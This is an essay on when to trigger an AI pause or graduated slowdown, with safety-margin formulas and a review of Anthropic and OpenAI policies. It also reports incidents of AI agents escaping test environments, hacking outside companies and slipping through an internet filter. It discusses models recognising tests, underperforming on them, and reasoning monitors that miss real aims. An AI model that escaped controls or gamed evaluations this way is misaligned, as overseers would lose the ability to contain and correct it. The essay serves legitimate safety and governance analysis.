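# Slowing AI Gradually and Acting Early as Protection against a Mistimed Pause

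## The timing decision and the terms it needs

An AI pause is a halt in developing more capable AI systems, meant to give safety research, security and government oversight time to catch up. Most proposals cover only the frontier, meaning the few most capable models and the companies that build them. A slowdown has the same purpose but lets development continue more slowly.

In the summer of 2026, preparing for a possible slowdown won support across the leading AI companies. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in model training and that developers might have to pace their work so society could adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies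 published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the full text. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or name a date or capability level at which anyone should. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but did want the option of slowing down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). So even if governments build everything the signers asked for, someone still has to decide when to use it.

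### Why a few months matter

AI companies already use their models to write much of the code that goes into the next models. If AI takes over the rest of the research as well, each generation could shorten the wait for the next, which is called recursive self-improvement. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted at length in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that slow human research left gaps between models, which researchers used to probe the newest system and design better tests. Automated research would close those gaps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives this as a reason to slow down.

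The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has named two milestones along this path. The *Automated Coder* is an AI that automates software engineering so fully that a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives team members' median dates for the Automated Coder, which range from 2027 to 2030, each with substantial uncertainty. In its worked example, getting from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes a year and a half at full speed.

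*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how capability grows over that year and a half, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and an AI at the top of the scale does research ten times as fast as one at the bottom on the same hardware. The two effects compound, so research speed rises 28-fold over the 18 months. Capability reaches only about 0.3 in the first year, then rises from 0.5 to 1 in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger also occurs.

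Gan's figures are assumed, not measured. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan chose the growth rates as illustrations. But on any curve of roughly this shape, a timing error of a given length matters much less near the start than near the end. By Gan's formulas, capability rises by 0.04 in the first three months and by 0.5 in the last three.

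The *lead* also limits how long a pause can last. It is the time a developer or country can delay before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months in raw capability. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and from algorithms discovered in the US. The gaps between American companies are smaller. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted on LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

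A pause on a fixed calendar date looks unworkable, because forecasters on a single team disagree by three years about when the Automated Coder will arrive, and the lead is at most a year. Tying the pause to a capability level instead removes some of that uncertainty, but someone then has to know which level is dangerous.

### Pausing too late and pausing too early

The *danger threshold* is the capability level beyond which continuing at full speed is too risky. There may be no sudden jump in risk at that level. On Gan's curve, the monthly chance of catastrophe rises smoothly from under half a percent at the start to about 70 percent at the end, so someone has to choose where to set the threshold. A regulator who refused to accept more than about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe per month would set it at month 13, when capability is 0.35. That placement depends on guesses about how dangerous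 the models are and how well safety research works, and the threshold should be earlier if those guesses are too optimistic.

A late pause begins after development has crossed the threshold, when the dangerous system already exists. The company may be running it internally, or a foreign intelligence service may have stolen a copy, and halting further training would not reverse either. A pause can also come late because people are slow to agree that a milestone has been reached. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everybody agrees the Automated Coder has arrived, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

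An early pause may do less good than a later one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main reason in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Before a highly capable system exists, safety researchers have to work on its weaker precursors and on theory. Once they have the system, they can run it under constraints, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress will be very rapid for weeks to months just after the system becomes available, fast for perhaps a year after that, and then subject to diminishing returns over a long period. For many settings of his models, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

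This is a good argument against pausing years ahead of time, but a weaker one for waiting until the last moment. The burst of progress is an assumption of the model, and it depends on researchers being able to study a very capable system without losing control of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, and they ran on models much less capable than the systems Bostrom has in mind.

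The two errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. A government can lift an early pause, but it cannot move a late one back to before the threshold, and the catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control. An early pause does not itself end human control, though it can still do serious damage. A country that uses six months of an eight-month lead on a mistimed pause has two months left for a well-timed one. Bostrom adds that people who conclude the first pause was pointless will be less willing to accept a second. An early pause can even lead to the late error by using up the time and goodwill that a later pause would have needed.

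### Three responses on one curve

The simplest response is a single pause. Developers work at full speed until they reach the best estimate of the danger threshold, and then stop.

A more cautious rule places the *trigger*, the observable condition that starts the pause, below the best estimate of the danger threshold. The trigger might be a score on a capability test, an amount of training compute or a milestone such as the Automated Coder. The distance between the trigger and the estimate is the *safety margin*, which a regulator can state in capability, compute or months of full-speed progress.

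A *graduated slowdown* lets capability keep rising, but limits how fast, and the regulator can tighten or loosen the limit as evidence comes in. Many supporters of pacing have something like this in mind. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a signer of the July letter whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but favours slowing down enough to steer.

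Suppose a developer on Gan's curve can delay for at most six months in total and believes the danger threshold is 0.35, which full-speed development reaches in month 13. The true threshold may be there, or three months of progress sooner, at 0.21, or three months later, at 0.60. The first rule pauses for six months at 0.35. The second has a three-month margin, so it pauses for six months at 0.21. The third also starts at 0.21 but moves along the curve at half speed until it has used the same six months of delay. The six-month limit and the three-month error are invented for illustration; the capability levels and dates follow from Gan's formulas.

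| Response | Reaches 0.21 | Reaches 0.35 | Reaches 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | month 10 | month 13 | month 16 |
| One pause at the best guess | month 10 | month 13, stays until 19 | month 22 |
| Trigger with a three-month margin | month 10, stays until 16 | month 19 | month 22 |
| Graduated slowdown at half speed | month 10 | month 16 | month 22 |

If the estimate is right, the single pause does best. The developer spends all six months on safety work just below the danger threshold, using the most capable models that can still be studied at acceptable risk. A developer that pauses early to leave a margin spends the same six months on weaker models, then passes the threshold at full speed in month 19 with no delay left. A developer that slows gradually reaches the threshold in month 16 with three of its six months of delay left.

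If the danger lies three months nearer, at 0.21, the developer who trusted the best guess runs past it at full speed for three months and stops at 0.35, well inside the dangerous range. With the margin, the pause begins exactly at the threshold, but only because the margin happens to equal the error. If the error were four months, the pause would come a month late. The slowdown doubles the time development takes to get from 0.21 to 0.35, but development then continues, and by month 19 the slowed developer has reached 0.45 while the developer who paused late is still at 0.35. A slowdown that starts at the threshold therefore needs its own margin, unless somebody notices the danger and tightens the slowdown.

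If the danger lies further off, at 0.60, all three developers reach it in month 22, after using their full six months of delay. The developer following the margin rule used all six months with models at 0.21, then went from 0.21 to 0.60 in six months at full speed. The one that paused once used all six at 0.35. The one that slowed gradually spread its delay over the whole way to 0.60, with half of it above 0.35, where models are more useful for safety research. At full speed, going from 0.60 to top-expert-dominating AI takes two months, so a developer with no delay left at 0.60 has very little time to react.

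The table makes the two pauses look better than it should, because it assumes that development resumes on the same curve afterwards. It leaves out *overhang*, the hardware and algorithmic progress that can build up during a pause and cause a jump when the pause ends.

### How a pause ends

Both pauses in the table are *fixed-length pauses* because they end after six months regardless of what anyone has learned by then. What they sacrifice is known in advance, and rivals and investors can plan around the end date. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is close to this type, although "at least" leaves the end date somewhat open. The same is true of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months.

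An *open-ended pause* lasts until evidence shows that it is safe to continue. The advocacy group PauseAI contrasts its proposal with the 2023 letter on this point, because it wants no resumption until there is broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute similarly called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories to this newer statement.

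In theory, an open-ended pause handles a wrong estimate better. If the danger turns out to lie at 0.60, a developer stopped at 0.21 could pass good tests and resume after a month or two, with most of the lead intact. If the danger lies at 0.21, nobody resumes just because month 16 has come. The outcome then depends on the test for release. A test that nobody can pass would turn the pause into a permanent ban, a risk Bostrom lists among the ways a pause can go wrong.

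The length of a country's lead also limits how long it can pause alone, whatever the evidence shows by the time its rival catches up. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this rules out a purely domestic solution. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

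## Setting the trigger below the estimated danger point

The trigger for a pause should be set below the best estimate of the danger threshold, because a developer can lift an open-ended pause that began too early but can't undo the harm caused by starting one too late. How far below depends on how wrong the estimate could be, how quickly anyone would notice the error, and how bad it would be to cross the threshold.

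### What the margin has to cover

A developer can follow its own rule exactly and still cross the danger threshold, for four reasons.

First, the estimate may be wrong, since nobody has studied a model at the threshold.

Second, a test may understate what a model can do. Anthropic (2023) warned of this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for matching safeguards to capability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test of a dangerous skill it has. Models may also recognise tests more often than the company believes, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation.

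Third, capability grows between tests. A model can pass the trigger the day after one test, and nobody will know until the next.

Fourth, development continues for a while after the alarm, because staff have to check the result, agree on what it means and shut down training runs.

A cautious rule counts every delay in full, because delays never cancel. The error in the estimate and the error in the test will sometimes cancel if they are independent, so their standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, standard deviations of 3 months and 2 months combine to 3.6 months, not 5.

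### A worked margin

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a developer estimates that the danger threshold is at month 12 of full-speed progress. The uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 months, so the threshold has about a two-thirds chance of falling between months 9 and 15. A pause takes one month to take effect. After that, capability stays constant until the pause ends, and the pause has no fixed length.

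The developer crosses the threshold if it lies before the month the stop takes effect. For a trigger at month t, the chance of crossing is Φ((t + 1 − 12)/3), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z standard deviations above the mean.

| Trigger | Stop takes effect | Chance of crossing | Improvement on the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 11 | Month 12 | 50% | |
| Month 8 | Month 9 | 15.9% | 34.1 points |
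| Month 5 | Month 6 | 2.3% | 13.6 points |
| Month 2 | Month 3 | 0.13% | 2.1 points |

Setting the trigger one month before the estimated danger point still leaves a 50% chance of crossing it, because the delay in stopping uses up the whole margin. Each further three months of margin gives up the same amount of progress but adds less safety than the previous three.

To choose among the rows, the developer has to put a price on crossing. Let L be that loss, measured in the months of progress that someone would give up to avoid it. Letting development run a little longer gains progress, and it adds some chance of crossing. If the stop takes effect z standard deviations from the estimate, the added chance per month is φ(z)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density (the height of the bell curve) and σ is the standard deviation. Going on is worthwhile as long as L × φ(z)/σ is less than the one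 month gained. The best place to stop is where the two are equal:

φ(z) = σ/L

The curve is symmetrical, so the equation has one solution before the estimate and another equally far after it. The earlier one is the right place to stop, because by the later one the developer has already taken nearly all the risk, and stopping slightly earlier or later would be better.

With σ = 3 months and L = 100 months, φ(z) is 0.03 and z is −2.27. The stop should take effect 6.8 months before the estimated danger point, at month 5.2, so the trigger should be set at month 4.2. The chance of crossing the danger point is then 1.1 percent. If L were below about 7.5 months, the equation would have no solution and the developer would do best never to stop. An L of 100 months is only about eight years of progress, which seems low for a permanent loss of human control.

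### Uncertainty, stakes and fat tails

Raising L tenfold, to 1,000, moves the stop from 6.8 to 9.4 months before the estimate. Doubling σ to 6 months while L stays at 100 moves it to 11.7. Solving the rule for the margin shows why:

margin = σ × √(2 ln(0.4 L/σ))

The margin is more sensitive to the standard deviation σ than to the stakes L, because σ multiplies the whole expression while L sits inside a logarithm and a square root. L would have to be almost 150 times as large to raise the margin from 6.8 to 11.7 months on its own. Better measurement lets the developer safely use more progress before the trigger. Halving σ to 1.5 months cuts the margin from 6.8 to 3.8 months, a gain of three months.

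This result depends heavily on the bell curve, whose thin tails imply that errors of four standard deviations almost never happen. That is hard to believe about a threshold nobody has observed, so the last row of the next table uses a distribution with fatter tails, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 3 months. Each entry is the number of months before the estimated danger point that the stop should take effect.

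| Uncertainty about the threshold | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, σ = 3 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| Normal, σ = 6 | 11.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| Fat-tailed, σ = 3 | 5.7 | 11.1 | 20.1 |

At L = 100 the fat-tailed margin is shorter, since this distribution also puts more probability close to the estimate. But each tenfold rise in the stakes above that nearly doubles the margin. With fat tails, two people who agree completely about the evidence can want very different margins because they disagree about how bad crossing the danger point would be.

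Many of these entries put the trigger in the past. With σ = 6 and L = 100, the stop should take effect at month 0.3, so the alarm should have gone off before month 0. With σ = 3, adding a 2-month measurement error raises the combined standard deviation to 3.6 months and the margin to 7.9. Allowing one month to stop and up to three months between tests brings the total to 11.9 months, which puts the trigger at about month 0. A developer who finds this unacceptable can test more often, stop faster or learn more about where the threshold lies. Calling the margin excessive while accepting the other inputs implies that crossing the threshold would do less harm than assumed.

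### The buffer Anthropic tried

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a numerical margin. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter requirements for security and safeguards, and committed the company to pausing training before a model outgrew the safeguards in place. Because developers train models in discrete sizes and thorough tests take time, a run could overshoot a level before anyone noticed. Anthropic therefore aimed to have its tests give a warning at a sixth of the *effective compute* at which it expected real concern. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The company would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

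In the worst case, a model that falls just short of the trigger at one test has four times the effective compute by the next, which still leaves it a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. How much time that leaves depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold gain in effective compute per year. At that rate, the full buffer lasts almost ten months and the remaining factor of 1.5 lasts about two. If automated research doubled the pace, which in the same illustration means an 81-fold gain per year, the remaining factor would last about five weeks. A buffer fixed in compute therefore gives less time as AI research speeds up, and a regulator who uses one would have to keep widening it.

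The response to an alarm resembled an open-ended pause. Anthropic would stop training and work out whether the test had been too strict. If it had, the company would write new tests and update the policy before going on. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

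Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, after about a year, and asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Reviewing that year, the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests had also lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month one to six months, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test more often but less well.

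Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be. That is a fair objection to a sixfold buffer but an odd reason to set no number at all, because under the stopping rule greater uncertainty calls for a wider margin. A company that can't measure its buffer could set a generous one and narrow it as the tests improve. "Sufficiently far" might mean more than sixfold in practice, but nobody outside the company can tell.

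The 2026 version moves further from a fixed trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and argues each case individually. It commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other situation is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which Anthropic would then have to match. Outside those situations, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

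Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments". The person who led the rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. They also accept that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. The new version creates a problem for anyone writing a trigger, because the size of Anthropic's lead over other developers can decide when a delay ends, regardless of how close the model is to danger.

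### Acting before the evidence is in

Anthropic has nevertheless acted early more than once. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. It had ruled out that need for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that upcoming models faced an increasing risk of reaching the threshold. The policy at the time required the stronger standard unless Anthropic could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

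The measures included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. They did not stop the release. Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 protections* that starting early let it test and refine the protections before it needed them, and that it could remove or adjust them if the model proved to be below the threshold. An early trigger is much easier to accept when it leads only to some extra computing and a few wrongly blocked questions, so we can infer little from this example about whether a company would halt training on equally thin evidence.

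In November 2026 Anthropic declared a different threshold met, based partly on a forecast. Its 2026 policy counts the threshold for automated AI research as met if the company observes *or expects* AI to double the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold, judging by its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

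A trigger based on expectations has a built-in margin because it can take effect before the dangerous model exists. The size of that margin depends on the forecasters. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define, and it revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the policy, meeting the threshold calls for more logging of AI development, ambitious security research and outside review of the company's risk reports, but it doesn't automatically lead to a pause.

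It would help to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for milder versions of the same safeguards, as the policy suggests. Anthropic did something close to this for sabotage. By February 2026, it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, so it promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

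A margin can also be set as a ratio of risks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Scaling* tentatively suggests placing the ASL-3 threshold at a hundredth of the risk that defines ASL-4, with risk measured before any safeguards. This avoids translating danger into compute or test scores, but it requires estimating very small probabilities. The margin can also be far wider than it appears. On Gan's curve, where the monthly chance of catastrophe climbs to about 70 percent, a hundredth of the final level is 0.7 percent, which is not much above where the curve begins.

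### How fisheries set their margins

US fisheries managers use a formula for the same problem. For each fish stock, scientists estimate an overfishing limit, the largest catch that would not amount to overfishing. The estimate is uncertain, so managers set the catch limit below it. On the Pacific coast they calculate:

catch limit = overfishing limit × exp(σ·Φ⁻¹(P*))

P* is the chance of overfishing that managers will accept, and σ is the uncertainty in the scientists' estimate on a logarithmic scale. Φ⁻¹ converts the accepted chance into a number of standard deviations. With P* = 0.45 and σ = 0.36, the exponent is 0.36 × −0.126, and the catch limit is 4.4 percent below the overfishing limit.

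Scientists recommend σ, a regional council chooses P*, and both numbers are public. This separation is useful because it helps show whether people disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept. AI companies tend to merge the two questions into one judgement about whether a model is far enough from danger, which makes these disagreements hard to tell apart.

The figure of 0.36 also has an empirical basis. In 2011 Stephen Ralston and colleagues measured how much successive assessments of the same stock disagreed, using 17 Pacific stocks. AI developers could similarly compare their own past predictions of when models would pass particular tests. Assessments can still agree and be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption. The Pacific managers later raised the starting value for their best-studied stocks to 0.5, which makes the cut 6.1 percent, and let the value increase as an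 assessment ages. An AI regulator could likewise widen the margin for every month since the last full test.

The level of risk that fisheries accept should not be carried over to AI. In the worked example above, a 45 percent chance of crossing corresponds to a margin of about 11 days. By the stopping rule, that margin would be right only if crossing were less harmful than losing eight months of progress. Fisheries can tolerate such odds because stocks usually recover from one year of overfishing and managers can lower the next limit. To reach the 1.1 percent risk that the stopping rule gave at L = 100, they would have to cut the catch by 56 percent.

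In 2023, by the federal government's count, 94 percent of fish stocks with a known status were not subject to overfishing. But managers introduced these buffers together with binding annual catch limits and penalties for exceeding them, so it is hard to say how much of that success is due to the buffers.

A safety margin sized for random error does not cover errors that all run in the same direction. The standard rule for New England groundfish, such as cod and flounder, aimed for a fishing rate 25 percent below the overfishing level, a much larger margin than the Pacific's 4.4 percent. John Wiedenmann and Olaf Jensen found in 2018 that fleets had often stayed within their limits and still taken too large a share of the fish, because assessments had repeatedly overestimated how many there were. Capability tests could fail in the same way if every developer relied on similar tests and models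 had learned to recognise them.

### Two pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are examples of a late trigger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks that had failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

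The next day, it was disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken out and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On August 7, it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, a threshold in its safety framework. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

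The Astra decision had some safety margin, since OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that the model *might* have crossed the line. But OpenAI made the decision after the break-in, and it acknowledged that it had not previously applied its monitoring to every training run in which models could use tools.

OpenAI then shortened the time needed to stop concerning activity. Under the new rules, its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Part of the system reads the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's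 real aims.

The controls failed again about a month later, on September 20. An agent on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company first stopped the affected run, then widened the pause to all training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and attacked the system further to look for other gaps.

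This was an open-ended pause with a fairly clear test for release, and it ended on October 1. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

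Both pauses came late by OpenAI's own standards, because a model had already done what the safeguards were meant to prevent, though neither incident caused a catastrophe. In the second incident, OpenAI had already strengthened its network controls during the summer and resumed some work under them, but the controls still had a hole. The tests used to decide whether resuming is safe can be wrong, just like the tests used to decide when to pause.

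By November, stopping had become even faster. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In the worked example, an instant stop shortens the margin by one month. Most of the margin covers uncertainty about the threshold, which a faster stop doesn't reduce, and somebody still has to give the order.

A more basic change would be to require developers to justify continuing a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under a strict version of this rule, missing evidence would be enough to stop a run, even without an incident. Anthropic's six-week delay in November came closer to this than OpenAI's pauses did, since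 Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

### Pausing on a test result

In a 2023 debate about whether to pause AI, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, preferred a conditional pause to an unconditional pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. The conditional pause he favored would start when standard tests show that a model has reached a set level of risk, "with some room for error built in". Development would resume only when the developer has enough evidence that the danger won't arise.

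Shah's main reason, much like Bostrom's, was that safety researchers get more done with more powerful models. Waiting might also lead to a longer pause, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. Society would gain experience with stronger systems in the meantime. A conditional pause should also be easier to adopt, since most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing.

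An unconditional pause has the advantage that, if it starts now, it can't come too late. Shah answered that a low enough trigger makes the risk of pausing too late tiny. Shah suggested pausing once an AI agent could pass 10 of the 12 tasks that ARC Evals, a testing organisation, had designed to measure whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. The trigger would fail only if a model escaped during training or testing, or deliberately did badly on the tests. Shah thought both would be extremely hard, probably beyond human ability, and called the chance that a model could do either before it could pass 10 of the tasks "negligible".

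In 2023, one commenter replied that the tests might work and still give too little warning, because only a small step separates a reliable general assistant from an AI that could run a company. Even if every developer stopped on time, algorithms would keep improving, and people could adapt models that were already public until they reached the forbidden level. A wider margin would help, but the commenter asked whether a properly cautious trigger "shouldn't have triggered today already". With a standard deviation of 6 months, the worked example also implies that the trigger should already have occurred.

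In response, Shah proposed testing the strongest models throughout the pause and tightening the controls if they improved, withdrawing released models where necessary. That rules out publishing the weights of models near the trigger, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Shah also suggested having at least three auditors test each model and paying them according to how much ability they drew out of it. This would reduce the measurement error and so allow a smaller margin.

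"Negligible" looks too confident after 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment before anyone had stopped work because of a test score. Shah had in mind agents escaping permanently with a copy of the model, which is harder than getting out of a test environment but is a related kind of failure. The *Risk Report* names sudden changes in capability with scale as another limitation of Anthropic's safety argument. If a model can jump past several warning levels at once, testing more often between training runs won't catch it, so the margin has to be wider than the largest plausible jump.

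Low triggers are also politically weak, because a well-chosen one nearly always goes off while models still look safe. In the worked example with L = 100, there is an almost 99 percent chance that the threshold lies beyond the trigger, so people arguing for an exception will usually be right that the current model is safe. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a trigger similar to Shah's, a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks testing autonomy. In October 2024 the company concluded that such abilities did not require the stronger safeguards, and it downgraded the trigger to a checkpoint that called for more testing and faster preparation. That conclusion may well have been correct, but a company that relaxes its policy every time a warning level turns out to be harmless will have no safety margin left when it reaches a dangerous one.

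## Checking that going slower lowers the risk

A trigger and a margin determine only when a slowdown begins. The slowdown may not make anyone safer, because a developer that slows down also spends longer running dangerous models. Gan's model, used for the capability curve in the earlier examples, can also be used to work out when the extra time helps and when it does harm.

### The parts of the model

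A developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research raises F, the capability of its best model on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. Safety research raises S, a stock of safety knowledge that protects every later model as well as the current one. The rate at which catastrophe threatens, per month, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

- h(F) is the *state hazard*, the monthly danger of operating a model with capability F. The longer the model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions.
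- k(F) is the *step hazard*, the danger that comes with each unit of capability gained. It arises from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.
- Ḟ ("F-dot") is the speed at which capability rises, in units per month. Multiplying it by k(F) turns the step hazard into a monthly figure.
- e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains after safety research. Each 0.69 added to S halves it.

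Adding up the hazard over all the months gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

A pause removes step hazard but leaves state hazard. At month 13, where the earlier example put the danger threshold, the full-speed hazard is just under 5 percent a month, split evenly between the two. A developer that pauses there still runs a risk of about 2.4 percent for every month it operates its best model. By Gan's formulas, a one-year pause at that point carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody learns anything from it.

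### Where the inputs come from

Later sections use the same scenario, so its main inputs are worth setting out once.

| Input | Value | Whose choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe over that period at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project |
| The same chance if assessors cap each company's risk | 40 percent | AI Futures Project |
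| Lead, meaning the longest delay allowed at any capability level | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Share of the full-speed hazard in the last three months | three quarters | Gan |
| Split between state and step hazard at full speed | half and half | Gan |
| Computing power for capability research, safety research and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent | Gan |

The AI Futures Project's figures are judgments, not measurements. Gan cites much lower estimates of the danger, including a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100 from a group of forecasters and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers.

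The most important number is safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research reduces later risk. Gan worked backwards to estimate it. He treated the AI Futures Project's risk-capping regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for that pause to cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. He found that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

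So it would be circular to cite the model's main results as evidence that slowing works, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make slowing work. Amodei has argued that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years ago. That may well be true, but it doesn't give a figure for how much risk a month of research removes. The model is more useful for finding how low the productivity could be before slowing stopped helping.

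Gan also assumes that time matters much more to safety research than computing power does. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a company learns something by studying the models it runs, and the other half has diminishing returns to computing power. Giving safety research all of the developer's computing power, 20 times its usual share, speeds up learning only 2.7-fold. This assumption favours slowing down, because computing power is a poor substitute for extra months.

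### Adding up the hazard of a slower path

Leave out safety knowledge for the moment. To gain a small amount of capability dF at speed Ḟ, a developer needs dF/Ḟ months. Multiplying the hazard by that time gives

[h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ] × dF/Ḟ = h(F)/Ḟ · dF + k(F) · dF

The speed cancels out of the second term. Summing over the whole range from 0 to 1:

H = ∫ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF

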